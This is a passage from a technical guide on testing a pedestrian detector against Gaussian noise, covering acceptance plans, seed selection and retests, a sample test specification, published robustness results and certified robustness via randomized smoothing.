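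To work out how many of the detectors that pass are bad, testers would also need to know how good detectors usually are before the test. Göb and colleagues suggest adding this information to acceptance plans as a prior distribution. The result can depend heavily on the prior. For the pedestrian missed in 2 of 100 copies, the probability that p is at most 1% is only 8% if every value of p was equally likely beforehand. It is 94% if earlier tests suggested that p is usually small, with an average of 0.2%, and the prior has the shape that Göb and colleagues recommend when failures are rare. They insist that the prior come from past data or a careful survey of experts. A new detector has no such record, so the acceptance plan alone is the safer basis for a verdict.

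### Rules for a whole test set

A test set contains many pedestrians, so the rule has to combine their results into one verdict. It can use the worst result for any single pedestrian, the share of pedestrians with failing results, or the average miss rate.

The example requirement applies to each marked pedestrian, so the result depends on the one the detector is most likely to miss. Judging that pedestrian by the observed miss rate would be a mistake. Suppose each of 1,000 pedestrians has a true miss probability of 0.1%, and the testers run 100 copies of each. By chance alone, about five pedestrians will have two or more misses. The worst observed rate is then at least 2%, so the detector fails under the fixed-share rule even though its true miss probability is a tenth of the allowed limit.

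The proven-pass rule works better here. Suppose the detector passes only if every pedestrian passes an acceptance plan at 95% confidence. If even one pedestrian has a miss probability above 1%, that pedestrian passes at most 5% of the time, so the whole set also passes at most 5% of the time. The verdict on the set therefore needs no correction for the number of pedestrians. The stricter 986-copy plan from the previous section is for testers who want to claim that individual pedestrians meet the 1% limit even though others have failed.

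Good detectors can fail under this rule. If a detector's miss probability is 0.1% for every pedestrian, the plan with 299 copies would fail it on about 260 of the 1,000 by chance. The plan that permits 7 misses in 1,312 copies gives the same detector a 93% chance of passing on all 1,000.

The opposite is true for proven violations, because each additional pedestrian adds another chance of falsely reporting one. If all 1,000 pedestrians had a miss rate exactly at the limit, about 18 of them would be missed in four or more of their 100 copies. To keep the risk of any false report below 5%, the testers would have to raise the threshold from four misses to eight.

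If the requirement allows a share of bad scenes, the testers can treat each image as one item in an acceptance plan. Suppose at most 1% of the scenes the car meets may have a pedestrian above the limit. If the verdicts were always right, 299 randomly sampled scenes, all passing, would be enough for 95% confidence that the requirement is met. Since a bad scene can pass by chance up to 5% of the time, the testers need 314 scenes, all passing.

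A rule based on the average miss rate is easier to pass. With 100 noisy copies for each of 1,000 pedestrians, the testers could accept about 950 misses and still show that the average over this set is below 1%, even if the detector missed nine of the pedestrians every time. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, warns drug laboratories that averages can hide variation. In one of its examples, a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount, and three tests give 80%, 85% and 105%. The average of 90% is within the acceptable range even though two of the three results are too low.

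Real specifications often combine several rules. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case for an experimental emergency-braking system that its developers tested in simulation. One rule limits the average miss rate: the pedestrian detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Another limits the share of bad sequences: in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector must detect each pedestrian within 80 metres in at least four images.

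These limits are not equally strict. If misses were independent, a detector with a miss probability of 7% would miss a pedestrian at least twice in 4.2% of sequences. Keeping that figure within 1% would require a miss probability of about 3.3% or less. Engineers who set several limits should do this calculation, because one of the limits may be redundant.

### Seeds, retests and tuning

A computer generates its noise from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise. This makes tests reproducible but also easy to rig. A detector that misses a pedestrian with a probability of 2%, twice the limit, has a 0.24% chance of passing a test of 299 noisy copies without a miss. If a developer tries 1,000 seeds and reports the best one, the chance of a pass rises to 91%.

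The developer should therefore not choose the seed. An independent assessor can draw it after receiving the final version of the detector. The assessor should use a new seed for each version, because developers who know the noisy copies can adjust the detector to them.

FDA inspectors have found drug manufacturers using a similar trick, repeating a failed test until it passed and then ignoring the failures. The agency calls this "testing into compliance". It tells laboratories to fix the maximum number of retests in advance and to report all results. A laboratory may discard a result only if it can show what went wrong in the test.

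Noise testers have even less excuse than chemists to discard a miss. A chemist may have spilled some of the sample, but a tester can recreate the noisy image from its seed and run the detector again. If the detector misses the pedestrian again, that confirms the first result.

Retesting after a change to the detector is legitimate, but each retest adds to the risk that a detector that should fail will pass by chance. If a developer retests after each of 20 changes that have no effect, a detector with a miss probability of 1% has a 64% chance of passing the 299-copy test at least once. A project that expects to need up to five attempts can divide the 5% risk equally, allowing 1% for each. Each attempt then has to reach 99% confidence, which takes 459 copies without a miss.

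Tuning on the test images is harder to detect. If testers tell the developers which pedestrians the detector missed and the developers train it on those images, the next test will show only that the detector has learned those images, and it may still miss similar pedestrians elsewhere. Lowering the confidence threshold until the detector passes the test has the same effect.

Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which is meant to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which measures how reliable the system is. Developers can choose any images and seeds for debugging, but not for assessment.

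### What to do with a violating image

A violation on one image calls for an investigation, and the order of the steps matters.

1. Check the test. The label may be wrong, the noise may have entered at the wrong point, or pixel values may have overflowed. If the testers find such an error, they record it, correct it and repeat the test for every image it affected.
2. Find out how the detector failed. The saved boxes and scores show at which step it lost the pedestrian.
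3. Look for similar scenes. The FDA requires manufacturers to extend the investigation of a failed batch to other batches that may have the same fault. If the detector missed a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk, testers should collect more scenes of that kind and test them too.
4. Decide what to change. Developers can retrain the detector, or the project can exclude the conditions in which it fails, as Salvi and colleagues did with two groups of street photographs. A change to the tolerated miss rate has to come from the hazard analysis, not from the test result.
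5. Test again with new images. The old image can stay in a collection that developers use to check for known faults.

The image has to stay in the test set because the requirement covers every pedestrian marked in the set. Scher and Trügler suggest another way to deal with fragile predictions. In their example, an insurer that uses a classifier to decide on applications could have a person review the cases in which small changes to the data might alter the decision. A car can't wait for human review, but it could slow down or rely more on another sensor when a detection is fragile.

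### A test specification for the pedestrian detector

The specification below applies these choices to the example requirement. It assumes that test set 1 contains 250 images, each with four marked pedestrians. The values are illustrative.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Detector | Final version, with a confidence threshold of 0.25 and the same software settings as in the car |
| Images | Test set 1, which the developers have never seen, with 1,000 marked pedestrians in the region around the car's path |
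| Noise | Independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 on every pixel value of the 640 × 640 input; redraw values outside ±0.03, then clip the noisy pixel values to between 0 and 1 |
| Copies | 1,312 for each image, 328,000 in total |
| Seed | Drawn by an independent assessor after the developers hand over the detector |
| Miss | No final "person" box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled box; each box counts for one pedestrian only |
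| Verdict for one pedestrian | 0 to 7 misses: pass; 8 to 29: undecided; 30 or more: violation |
| Verdict for the detector | Pass only if all 1,000 pedestrians pass |
| False alarms | The 95% upper bound on the share of copies with a false alarm must be at most 0.1% |
| Attempts | One; a project that expects to need more must divide the 5% risk among them beforehand |
| Report | All counts, the seed, the software versions, the pedestrians missed on the clean images and any earlier attempts |

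The threshold of 30 misses includes the correction for 1,000 pedestrians, so the chance of wrongly reporting a violation for even one of them is below 5%. The figure for the false-alarm limit comes from the SMIRK safety case. The limit allows false alarms in just under 300 copies, so a detector would fail the test if it classified a lamp post as a pedestrian in every copy of a single image.

At 100 images a second, the whole test takes about 55 minutes. A detector with a miss probability of 0.1% for every pedestrian has a 93% chance of passing, but one with 0.2% would almost certainly fail on at least one pedestrian. A developer who finds this too strict can ask for a seven-hour test that uses 10,000 copies of each image and permits 83 misses for each pedestrian. The consumer's risk stays at 5%, but a detector with a miss probability of 0.5% for every pedestrian would pass about 99% of the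 time.

More copies do not help when the detector misses a pedestrian both with and without noise, and one such miss is enough to fail this specification. A project that can accept some of these misses has to state the permitted share in the requirement before the test.

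## What tests with Gaussian noise have found

Researchers designed most of the well-known noise tests to compare networks, not to check whether a network meets a requirement. These tests usually add much stronger noise than σ = 0.01, often make only one noisy copy of each image, and report average scores. A few recent results come from tests with noise closer to that of a real camera.

### ImageNet-C and its successors

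ImageNet-C, a 2018 collection of artificially damaged photographs, includes Gaussian noise at five severities, with strengths of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. Even the mildest is eight times as strong as the noise in the pedestrian example and is plainly visible as grain. The collection contains one noisy copy of each photograph at each severity. In 2019, researchers applied the same kinds of damage to three object-detection collections and published the damaged versions as COCO-C, Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C.

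One copy per image is enough to estimate an average, but results under such strong noise reveal little about small noise. Suppose that at σ = 0.01 a classifier fails on 1% of the copies of one image, which is at the limit, and on one in 74,000 copies of another. By the formula for a flat decision boundary, at σ = 0.08 it would fail on 39% of the first image's copies and 30% of the second's. The failure rates differ by a factor of more than 700 under the small noise, but only about 1.3 under the strong noise. Real boundaries are not flat, but the same problem arises whenever failures become common.

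### Ordinary training, noise and attacks

PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses weaker noise and more noisy copies of each test image, 100 in all. It covers 229 trained classifiers with ten network designs, on seven image collections. Its main score is the average share of noisy copies that a network classifies correctly. It counts only images that the network also classifies correctly without noise, so only failures that appear with noise lower the score.

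The most detailed comparison for Gaussian noise uses ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. One network had ordinary training, another trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and a third had adversarial training, in which each training image was altered by up to 8/255 per pixel value in a way chosen to cause errors.

Zhang and colleagues give the bound on the noise instead of σ, but their results suggest how strong the noise was. If σ equals the bound and the software clips larger values to it, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.72 times the bound. With a bound of 0.08, that is 0.057, almost the same as for uniform noise with a bound of 0.1. The ordinary network also scores almost the same under these two kinds of noise, at 61.9% and 61.7%. The strengths in the first column of the table assume this clipping.

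| Approximate noise strength | Ordinary training | Trained on Gaussian noise | Trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise (accuracy on all images) | 94.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| 0.023 | 96.2% (91.2%) | 99.2% (92.6%) | 99.5% (83.4%) |
| 0.057 | 61.9% (58.7%) | 92.2% (86.1%) | 96.7% (81.1%) |
| 0.072 | 44.2% (41.9%) | 83.4% (77.8%) | 94.5% (79.2%) |
| 0.086 | 30.6% (29.0%) | 70.5% (65.8%) | 91.5% (76.7%) |

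The network trained against attacks has the best published scores (the figures outside the brackets) at every strength. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks generally improves robustness to random noise "for free", and suggest there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise.

The figures in brackets lead to a different conclusion. They estimate the share of right answers across all images by multiplying the published scores by the accuracy on clean images. They are slightly too low because they ignore copies on which noise happens to correct a wrong answer. At the lowest strength, the network trained against attacks is the worst of the three, because it misclassifies 16% of the images even without added noise. It overtakes the noise-trained network only at a strength of about 0.07. A safety requirement that uses the true label counts every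 image, so training against attacks lowers the score when the noise is small. In Mu and Lim's guarantees, which also count every image, a network trained for random noise likewise scores higher than one trained against attacks.

The two ways of counting also explain why Zhang and colleagues disagree with Robey and colleagues, whose program includes images that the network misclassifies without noise. Zhang and colleagues regard including them as a possible inconsistency and leave them out.

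Here too, the average success rate hides worse results on some images. Under uniform noise with a bound of 8/255, the ordinary network classified 97.6% of the noisy copies correctly, but it reached a success rate of at least 99% on only 89.8% of the images that it could classify without noise. It therefore exceeded a 1% error limit on about one in ten of these images, compared with one in fifty for the network trained against attacks. With only 100 copies per image, some images will be on the wrong side of the limit by chance.

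### Gains and costs of training on noisy images

At the lowest strength in the table, training on Gaussian noise cut new failures from 3.8% to 0.8% of the copies. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 percentage points, or about 150 of the 10,000 test images. The net gain was about 1.4 points. At σ = 0.01, the ordinary network would probably have fewer new failures, so the loss in clean accuracy could well exceed the reduction in new failures. At the highest strength, the network trained on noise got 66% of all copies right, compared with 29% for the ordinary network.

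Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, explain why training on noisy images can make a classifier less accurate on clean ones. A classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and draws boundaries between the classes in the space of those features. Ordinary training leaves the features of noisy images from different classes poorly separated. Adding noisy images to the training set separates them better, but it makes the classes less distinct for clean images.

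As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues train the network to pack the clean images of each class tightly together, far from the boundaries between classes. They also train it to pull the noisy images of each class, as a group, towards the clean images of that class. Matching groups leaves the network more freedom to fit the data than forcing each noisy image to have the same features as its clean original. They report much better robustness with high accuracy on clean images. Although they trained on Gaussian noise alone, the networks were also more robust to hidden image areas and reduced resolution.

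They also show mathematically that training on Gaussian noise flattens the error surface around each image, so the network's error changes more smoothly as the pixel values change. This helps explain why the benefit can extend to other small disturbances.

The noise used in training should resemble the noise encountered in use. In PRBench, a network trained on uniform noise scored 49.3% under the strongest Gaussian noise, while one trained on Gaussian noise scored 70.5%. Part of that gap may come from the strength of the training noise rather than the shape of its distribution, because uniform noise is weaker than clipped Gaussian noise with the same bound.

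Training time matters less. One pass through the training images took three seconds for ordinary training or training on noise, and 30 seconds for training against attacks.

### Average precision of detectors under noise

*Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (Wu, 2025) reports the most direct recent measurements on object detectors. Wu tested six open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects that the user names in ordinary words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. The test used 5,000 COCO photographs, with one noisy copy of each at each of five strengths, from about 0.04 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are mean average precision multiplied by 100.

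| Detector | No noise | σ ≈ 0.04 | σ ≈ 0.08 | σ ≈ 0.20 | Loss from 0.04 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT B/32 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 11.9 | 48% |
| OWL-ViT B/16 | 24.9 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 9.0 | 61% |
| OWLv2 B/16 | 31.2 | 35.3 | 31.7 | 19.9 | 44% |
| OWLv2 L/14 | 34.3 | 35.7 | 34.7 | 28.2 | 21% |
| Grounding DINO (Tiny) | 31.3 | 29.9 | 27.3 | 18.1 | 39% |
| Detic | 22.8 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 8.5 | 60% |

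The scores without noise are hard to trust as a baseline. OWLv2 B/16 reportedly improves from 31.2 to 35.3 when noise is added, and it also scores above 36 on photographs with mild JPEG compression or slightly altered brightness. The score without noise may have been measured under different settings. Comparing scores between noise strengths is more reliable, and it shows large differences between detectors. As the noise got stronger, the larger OWLv2 L/14 lost about half as much of its score as B/16.

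Even Wu's mildest noise is four times as strong as the noise in the pedestrian example. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, tested much weaker noise, apparently with σ between 0.001 and 0.063. They ran Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs from Pascal VOC and dashcam images from BDD100K. On Pascal VOC, average precision did not fall at σ up to about 0.008, but it did fall at about 0.016 and above. On the dashcam images, it did not fall at σ up to about 0.016 and declined slightly beyond that. The example's σ of 0.01 is therefore close to the level at which noise begins to measurably affect this detector.

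A detector can exceed a 1% limit on misses while its average precision barely changes. Faster R-CNN scored 32.3 on the clean dashcam images. If noise made it miss 1% of the objects it had found, spread evenly across all kinds of object, the score would fall by only about 0.3 points. That drop would be easy to overlook because it is as large as the margin of error across the three training runs.

Neither study reports misses under Gaussian noise, and readers can't calculate them from average precision. Both studies average this score over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose a detector finds every object, with no false alarms, and each box has an IoU of 0.82. The boxes pass seven of the ten thresholds, so the detector scores 70. If noise lowers every box's IoU to 0.72, the boxes pass five thresholds and the score drops to 50, although the detector still misses nothing at τ = 0.5.

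Conversely, average precision can stay the same while a detector misses more objects in use. Wu kept every box with a confidence score of at least 0.1. If noise halved every score, the boxes would stay in the same order, and average precision would not change as long as the scores remained above 0.1. But a car that ignored boxes scoring below 0.25 would miss every pedestrian whose score had been between 0.25 and 0.5 before the noise.

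### The objects that suffer most

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) examined which objects open-vocabulary detectors stop detecting when image quality falls. Their main tests used pixelation, motion blur and the shimmer of hot air instead of Gaussian noise. They pixelated photographs by shrinking and then enlarging them, which removes fine detail.

Under pixelation, detectors kept much more of their score on objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels than on those of 32 × 32 pixels or less. They coped well with images of one or two objects, lost more of their score when there were over three, and did not get much worse beyond about ten. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference. In some crowded scenes, a detector put one large box around the whole group, which would leave most of the people in it without their own detection.

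There is reason to expect detectors to fail first on small objects under Gaussian noise too, because averaging independent noise over n pixels divides its strength by √n. The pedestrian at 50 metres in the earlier example covers about 19 × 6 pixels. The same person at 10 metres covers about 25 times as many, so the noise in their average brightness is about five times as strong at 50 metres. This is a reason to test distant pedestrians separately, but it doesn't predict how often a detector will miss them, because a detector does not simply average brightness.

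The choice of test images can hide how much accuracy a detector loses when images are degraded. Pathak and colleagues found that under the same severe pixelation, detectors kept about 60% of their score on ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller collections, but only a little over 30% on COCO. About 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are very small, compared with 42% in COCO, and half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object. A noise test using images of single, large pedestrians would make a detector look similarly robust.

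A detector's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, largely determined how much of its score the detector kept. Detectors with similar backbones lost similar amounts even when the rest of the design differed. Larger models usually did better, as in Wu's comparison of the two OWLv2 models. Training on more images had only a weak effect.

Retraining a detector for difficult conditions can also make it much worse on other images. Pathak and colleagues trained all parts of the detector GLIP-T on BDD100K, which includes rain, snow and fog. Its score on BDD100K rose from 31.4 to 66.4, but its score on COCO fell from 46.6 to 3.0. When they froze the original network and trained only a small added component, the detector scored 55.2 on BDD100K and 33.4 on COCO.

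### Recognising noise while the system runs

If a detector works well only up to a certain noise strength, a car could monitor its images and slow down when they become too noisy. Görnhardt and colleagues tested monitors that check the network's output for signs of a disturbance.

Their monitor uses a network that gives each object a string of values between 0 and 1 instead of the usual single score per class. Every class has its own code of zeros and ones, and any two codes differ in half of their positions. Because the string is longer than necessary, parts of it can contradict each other, and a disturbed image tends to produce more contradictions. A second, small network learns from clean images how much contradiction is normal at each level of confidence, and the monitor raises an alarm when an image departs too far from that level.

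A monitor's score is the probability that it rates a random disturbed image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, averaged over all strengths.

| Disturbance | Monitor's score |
|---|---|
| Attack that invents objects | 94.7% |
| Attack that changes class labels | 93.8% |
| Attack that makes objects disappear | 70.6% |
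| Gaussian noise | 50.2% |

The monitor's score stayed near 50% even when the noise was strong enough to lower average precision. On the dashcam images, it was 49.9% at σ = 0.063. A score near 50% matters little for weak noise, because the detector still works and an alarm would be unnecessary. An older method, which compares the network's output on the original image with its output on smoothed or simplified versions, scored 34.6% for Gaussian noise on Pascal VOC, meaning it tended to rate the noisy images as less suspicious than the clean ones.

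The result for disappearing objects may be more worrying for a pedestrian detector. The monitor caught only 1.7% of the images in which an attack had made objects disappear, with its alarm set to go off on 5% of clean images. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that the network becomes more confident that these objects are background. A monitor that examines detected objects gets little information about an object the detector has missed.

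Noise was easier to recognise in segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel and so gives the monitor far more output to examine. On Cityscapes street scenes, the score rose from 51% at the lowest noise strength to 91% at the highest, but on BDD100K it reached only 68%.

A monitor of the detector's output may therefore not enforce the noise limit in a project's requirement. Checking the noise at its source would be simpler. The car can read the camera's sensitivity setting and exposure time, and its engineers have measured the noise at each setting. The car can slow down when these settings go outside the range covered by the test.

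### Misses from size, clothing and fog

Small noise may be a minor cause of missed pedestrians compared with the pedestrians' appearance and the weather. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested an automated braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car braked if its detector, YOLOv5s trained on COCO, reported a pedestrian with enough confidence. They repeated each situation several times and changed one condition at a time.

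| Condition varied | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 per combination, for adults and children | Failures at short distance |
| Clothing brightness and contrast | 15 each for adults and children | Adults mostly found, with late braking in at least one case of bright clothing; children unreliable |
| 50% fog | 5 each for adults and children | Children missed every time; adults sometimes found late |

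In a separate comparison with the weather and clothing held constant, the detector consistently failed to report children with enough confidence to trigger braking, while its results for adults were fairly stable. A rule such as three hits in ten frames cannot correct misses this persistent. The failure with children was also much larger than the effect of Gaussian noise on Faster R-CNN at strengths similar to the example. This comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different detectors and measures, and Bennaceur and colleagues did not test Gaussian noise. But a noise test whose images showed only adults in clear weather could not have revealed the failure with children, however many noisy copies the testers made.

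Some repairs worked much better than others. Replacing YOLOv5s with the larger YOLOv5m raised mean average precision from 0.47 to 0.55, but the system was still unsafe because the car braked too late at short distances. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to slower processing, since YOLOv5m took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. That explanation is doubtful, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

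Retraining YOLOv5s on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians reduced collisions from 100% to 0% in the clear-weather situations that had previously failed, and raised the rate of successful braking in fog from 0% to 100%. Retraining on 50 examples made almost no difference. But if the fog result again comes from five runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is still 45%.

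They also changed the braking rule without retraining the detector. The car now began to brake gently at a confidence of 30% and braked fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from every run to 2 of 25, which suggests that the detector had often detected the children but given them too low a confidence score. The upper bound on the collision rate under the new rule is 23%. The new rule may also cause more false braking.

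## What a passed noise test leaves unproved, and methods that prove more

Suppose the pedestrian detector passes the example specification by missing each of the 1,000 marked pedestrians in at most 7 of 1,312 noisy copies. The testers have good evidence that random noise of strength 0.01 rarely hides those pedestrians in those images. They still do not know whether some other change, perhaps too faint for a person to see, would hide one of them every time.

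### Random noise and the shortest harmful change

A linear classifier shows how a system can withstand noise and still be easy to fool. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant a, and answers "pedestrian" if the total, w·x + a, is above zero. Here w is the list of weights and x the image. The most efficient way to lower the total is to change every pixel value in proportion to its weight, which moves the image straight towards the decision boundary. The shortest change that alters the answer has the length

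c = |w·x + a| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d but moves the image by only about σ towards or away from a flat boundary, so it has a real chance of changing the answer only if σ is comparable to c. By then it is roughly √d times as long as the shortest harmful change.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove limits on this ratio in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. For noise that changes the answer 1% of the time, their formulas give a ratio between 0.33√d and 1.10√d. If the boundary is flat, the exact value is √d/2.33. The example detector takes in d = 1,228,800 pixel values, so if its boundary were flat, noise that caused a miss in 1% of the copies would be about 477 times as long as the shortest change that causes a miss.

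The theorem also covers noise that is correlated between pixels, for which the ratio depends on how much of the noise lies along w. Suppose a camera's noise is identical within each block of 4 × 4 pixels, and the classifier gives all the pixels in a block the same weight. The component along w is then four times as strong as for independent noise with the same σ, so the ratio falls to a quarter.

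Franceschi and colleagues extend the result from flat boundaries, which neural networks do not have, to boundaries that fit between two close, parallel planes near the image. As evidence that real networks come close to meeting this condition, they show that slices through an ImageNet classifier's boundary along random directions look almost straight.

### Two thousand random draws per image

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random changes with deliberate ones on the same images. They trained small networks to tell two classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, and also tested two ready-made ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they used an attack program to search for a small change that altered the classifier's answer. Where the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball around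 the image, with a radius up to ten times the length of the attack. In high dimensions, nearly all of these changes lie close to the surface of the ball, so they behave much like Gaussian noise with a length equal to the ball's radius.

The columns for random changes show the share of attackable images whose answer changed in at least one of the 2,000 draws. The first two rows are medians over pairs of classes, and a dash marks an unmeasured value.

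| Test images | Attack succeeded | Random, up to 2 times as long | Random, up to 5 times as long | Random, up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

For 97.5% of the images on which the attack could fool ResNet50, 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's caused no errors. This fits the prediction that random changes become less effective as the number of dimensions grows, since the ImageNet classifiers take in 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as the CIFAR-10 networks.

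The numbers themselves do not fit so well. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at distance c, a random draw from a ball of radius r crosses it with a probability of at most

½ (1 − c²/r²)^(d/2)

For CIFAR-10 and r = 10c, that probability is about one in ten million per draw, so 2,000 draws should succeed for no more than one image in 5,000, but they succeeded for two in five. Either the boundaries curve towards many of the images, or the attack program did not find the shortest change. The second explanation is plausible because the program searched along only one direction for each image, and a shorter harmful change may have existed in another direction.

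In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding even strong random noise to the training images left the networks about as easy to attack and made them much less accurate.

How much this matters for a noise requirement is debatable. Liu and colleagues, whose work on YOLO detectors appears below, consider a network acceptable in practice if it withstands sensor noise with high probability, and add that making it robust to every small change often reduces performance significantly. Their view is reasonable for sensor noise alone, since that noise isn't chosen to cause errors.

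But a car's camera images can also change slightly in ways that are neither random nor malicious. Suppose an update to the camera's software sharpened the picture slightly and altered the pixel values by 0.005 on average. This would move the image by about 5.5 in one direction, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 typically moves it by only about 0.01 along any single direction. Because the update's shift is about 550 times as large, passing the noise test gives no assurance that the model would stay correct after the update.

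### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use random noise to build a system that provably withstands small attacks. The system makes many noisy copies of each image, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer on a large enough share of the copies, no small change to the image can alter the system's result.

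The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Let p_A be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to A.

1. An attacker changes the image x by an amount of length r. The noisy copies now scatter around the new position, so copies that lie far out in the direction of the attack become more common.
2. The vote suffers most if all the classifier's wrong answers lie exactly there. The worst possible classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.)
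3. For this classifier to assign a share p_A of the original copies to A, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, so it converts a share into a number of standard deviations.
4. The attack moves the image closer to the boundary by r. The share of copies for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
5. A still has the majority if this share is above one half, which means that r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

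The vote therefore keeps its answer for every change shorter than the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

With more than two classes, the same radius holds as long as p_A is above one half. The proof applies to any classifier, including networks of any size or design. A larger radius can't be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier, because any change longer than the radius would flip the majority for some classifier with the same votes.

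The lower bound p_A comes from a count, by the same binomial calculation as in the noise test. If all n copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, this gives:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p_A | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |

Using a thousand times as many copies increases the radius only two and a half times. Liu and colleagues calculate that a radius of 6σ would take about 3.9 billion copies, even at a lower confidence of 98%.

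The radius also shrinks with σ. With the σ of 0.01 from the pedestrian example, 100,000 agreeing copies would give a radius of 0.038. An attacker limited to that radius could change one pixel value by about ten steps on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, or every value in the image by less than a hundredth of a step.

Cohen and colleagues therefore use much stronger noise and train the classifier on noisy images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the vote was right on 67% of the images, and right with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image of this size, shifts every pixel value by a third of a step. With σ = 1, the vote was right on only 44% of the images, and right with a guaranteed radius of at least 3 on 12%. They point out that objects in larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so higher resolution allows a larger radius.

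### The guarantee belongs to the vote

This proof does not cover the original classifier, which may still give a wrong answer on the unaltered image or change its answer after a tiny attack. A car has the guarantee only if it runs the classifier on noisy copies of every camera image and uses the most common answer.

In the ImageNet test, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but a camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves only 0.033 seconds to process each one. The system also declined to answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close, and an attacker could increase that share. With 10,000 copies, it declined for only 1%.

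Calculating a radius takes far longer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. Testers have time to do this for a test set, but a car cannot do it for each new frame, and the radius for one image does not apply to the next.

An ordinary noise test on a classifier can still give a first estimate of how large a change a vote over noisy copies would tolerate. If the classifier is right on at least 99% of an image's noisy copies with σ = 0.01, a vote over such copies would stay right for every change to the image shorter than 0.023.

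In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured how much the radius shrinks when testers use fewer noisy copies of each image. They used the networks of Cohen and colleagues and kept the confidence at 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19%, depending on σ, and going down to 100 roughly halved it. On ImageNet, going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 reduced it by 18% to 30%.

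They also derive a rule of thumb that with n copies, the average radius is about 1 − 1.64z/√n of the radius with unlimited copies, where z is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence. By this rule, 10,000 copies give 95% of the radius with unlimited copies. The rule fails for images whose copies all get the same label, because their radius has no upper limit. In the table above, it grows by another 19% between 10,000 and 100,000 copies. The rule works better for images whose copies get different labels. For a first survey of a test set, 100 copies per image are still a sensible start, because testers can use the remaining computation on images whose radius falls just short of the requirement.

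### Medians for object detectors

A detector returns a list of boxes, so a simple majority vote over the noisy copies does not work. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the median of each box coordinate, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Averaging the coordinates would not work either, because if the detector places a box on the left of the image in some copies and on the right in others, the average box lies in the middle, where there may be nothing.

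The limits on the median follow from the same argument as the limits on the vote. An attack of length r can change the share of noisy copies in which a coordinate lies below a given value by at most a known amount. The median after the attack must therefore lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the values before the attack. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and r = 0.36, which give the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. They drew 2,000 noisy copies per image and wanted 99.999% confidence in each limit, so they had to use slightly wider limits, roughly the 100th and 1,900th of the 2,000 sorted values.

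Each of a box's four coordinates has a lower and an upper limit. The program computes the IoU with the labelled box for all 16 combinations of these limits and keeps the smallest. If this IoU is above 0.5 and the class label is the same at both of its limits, the box is certified to keep that label and an IoU above 0.5 under any change to the image shorter than 0.36.

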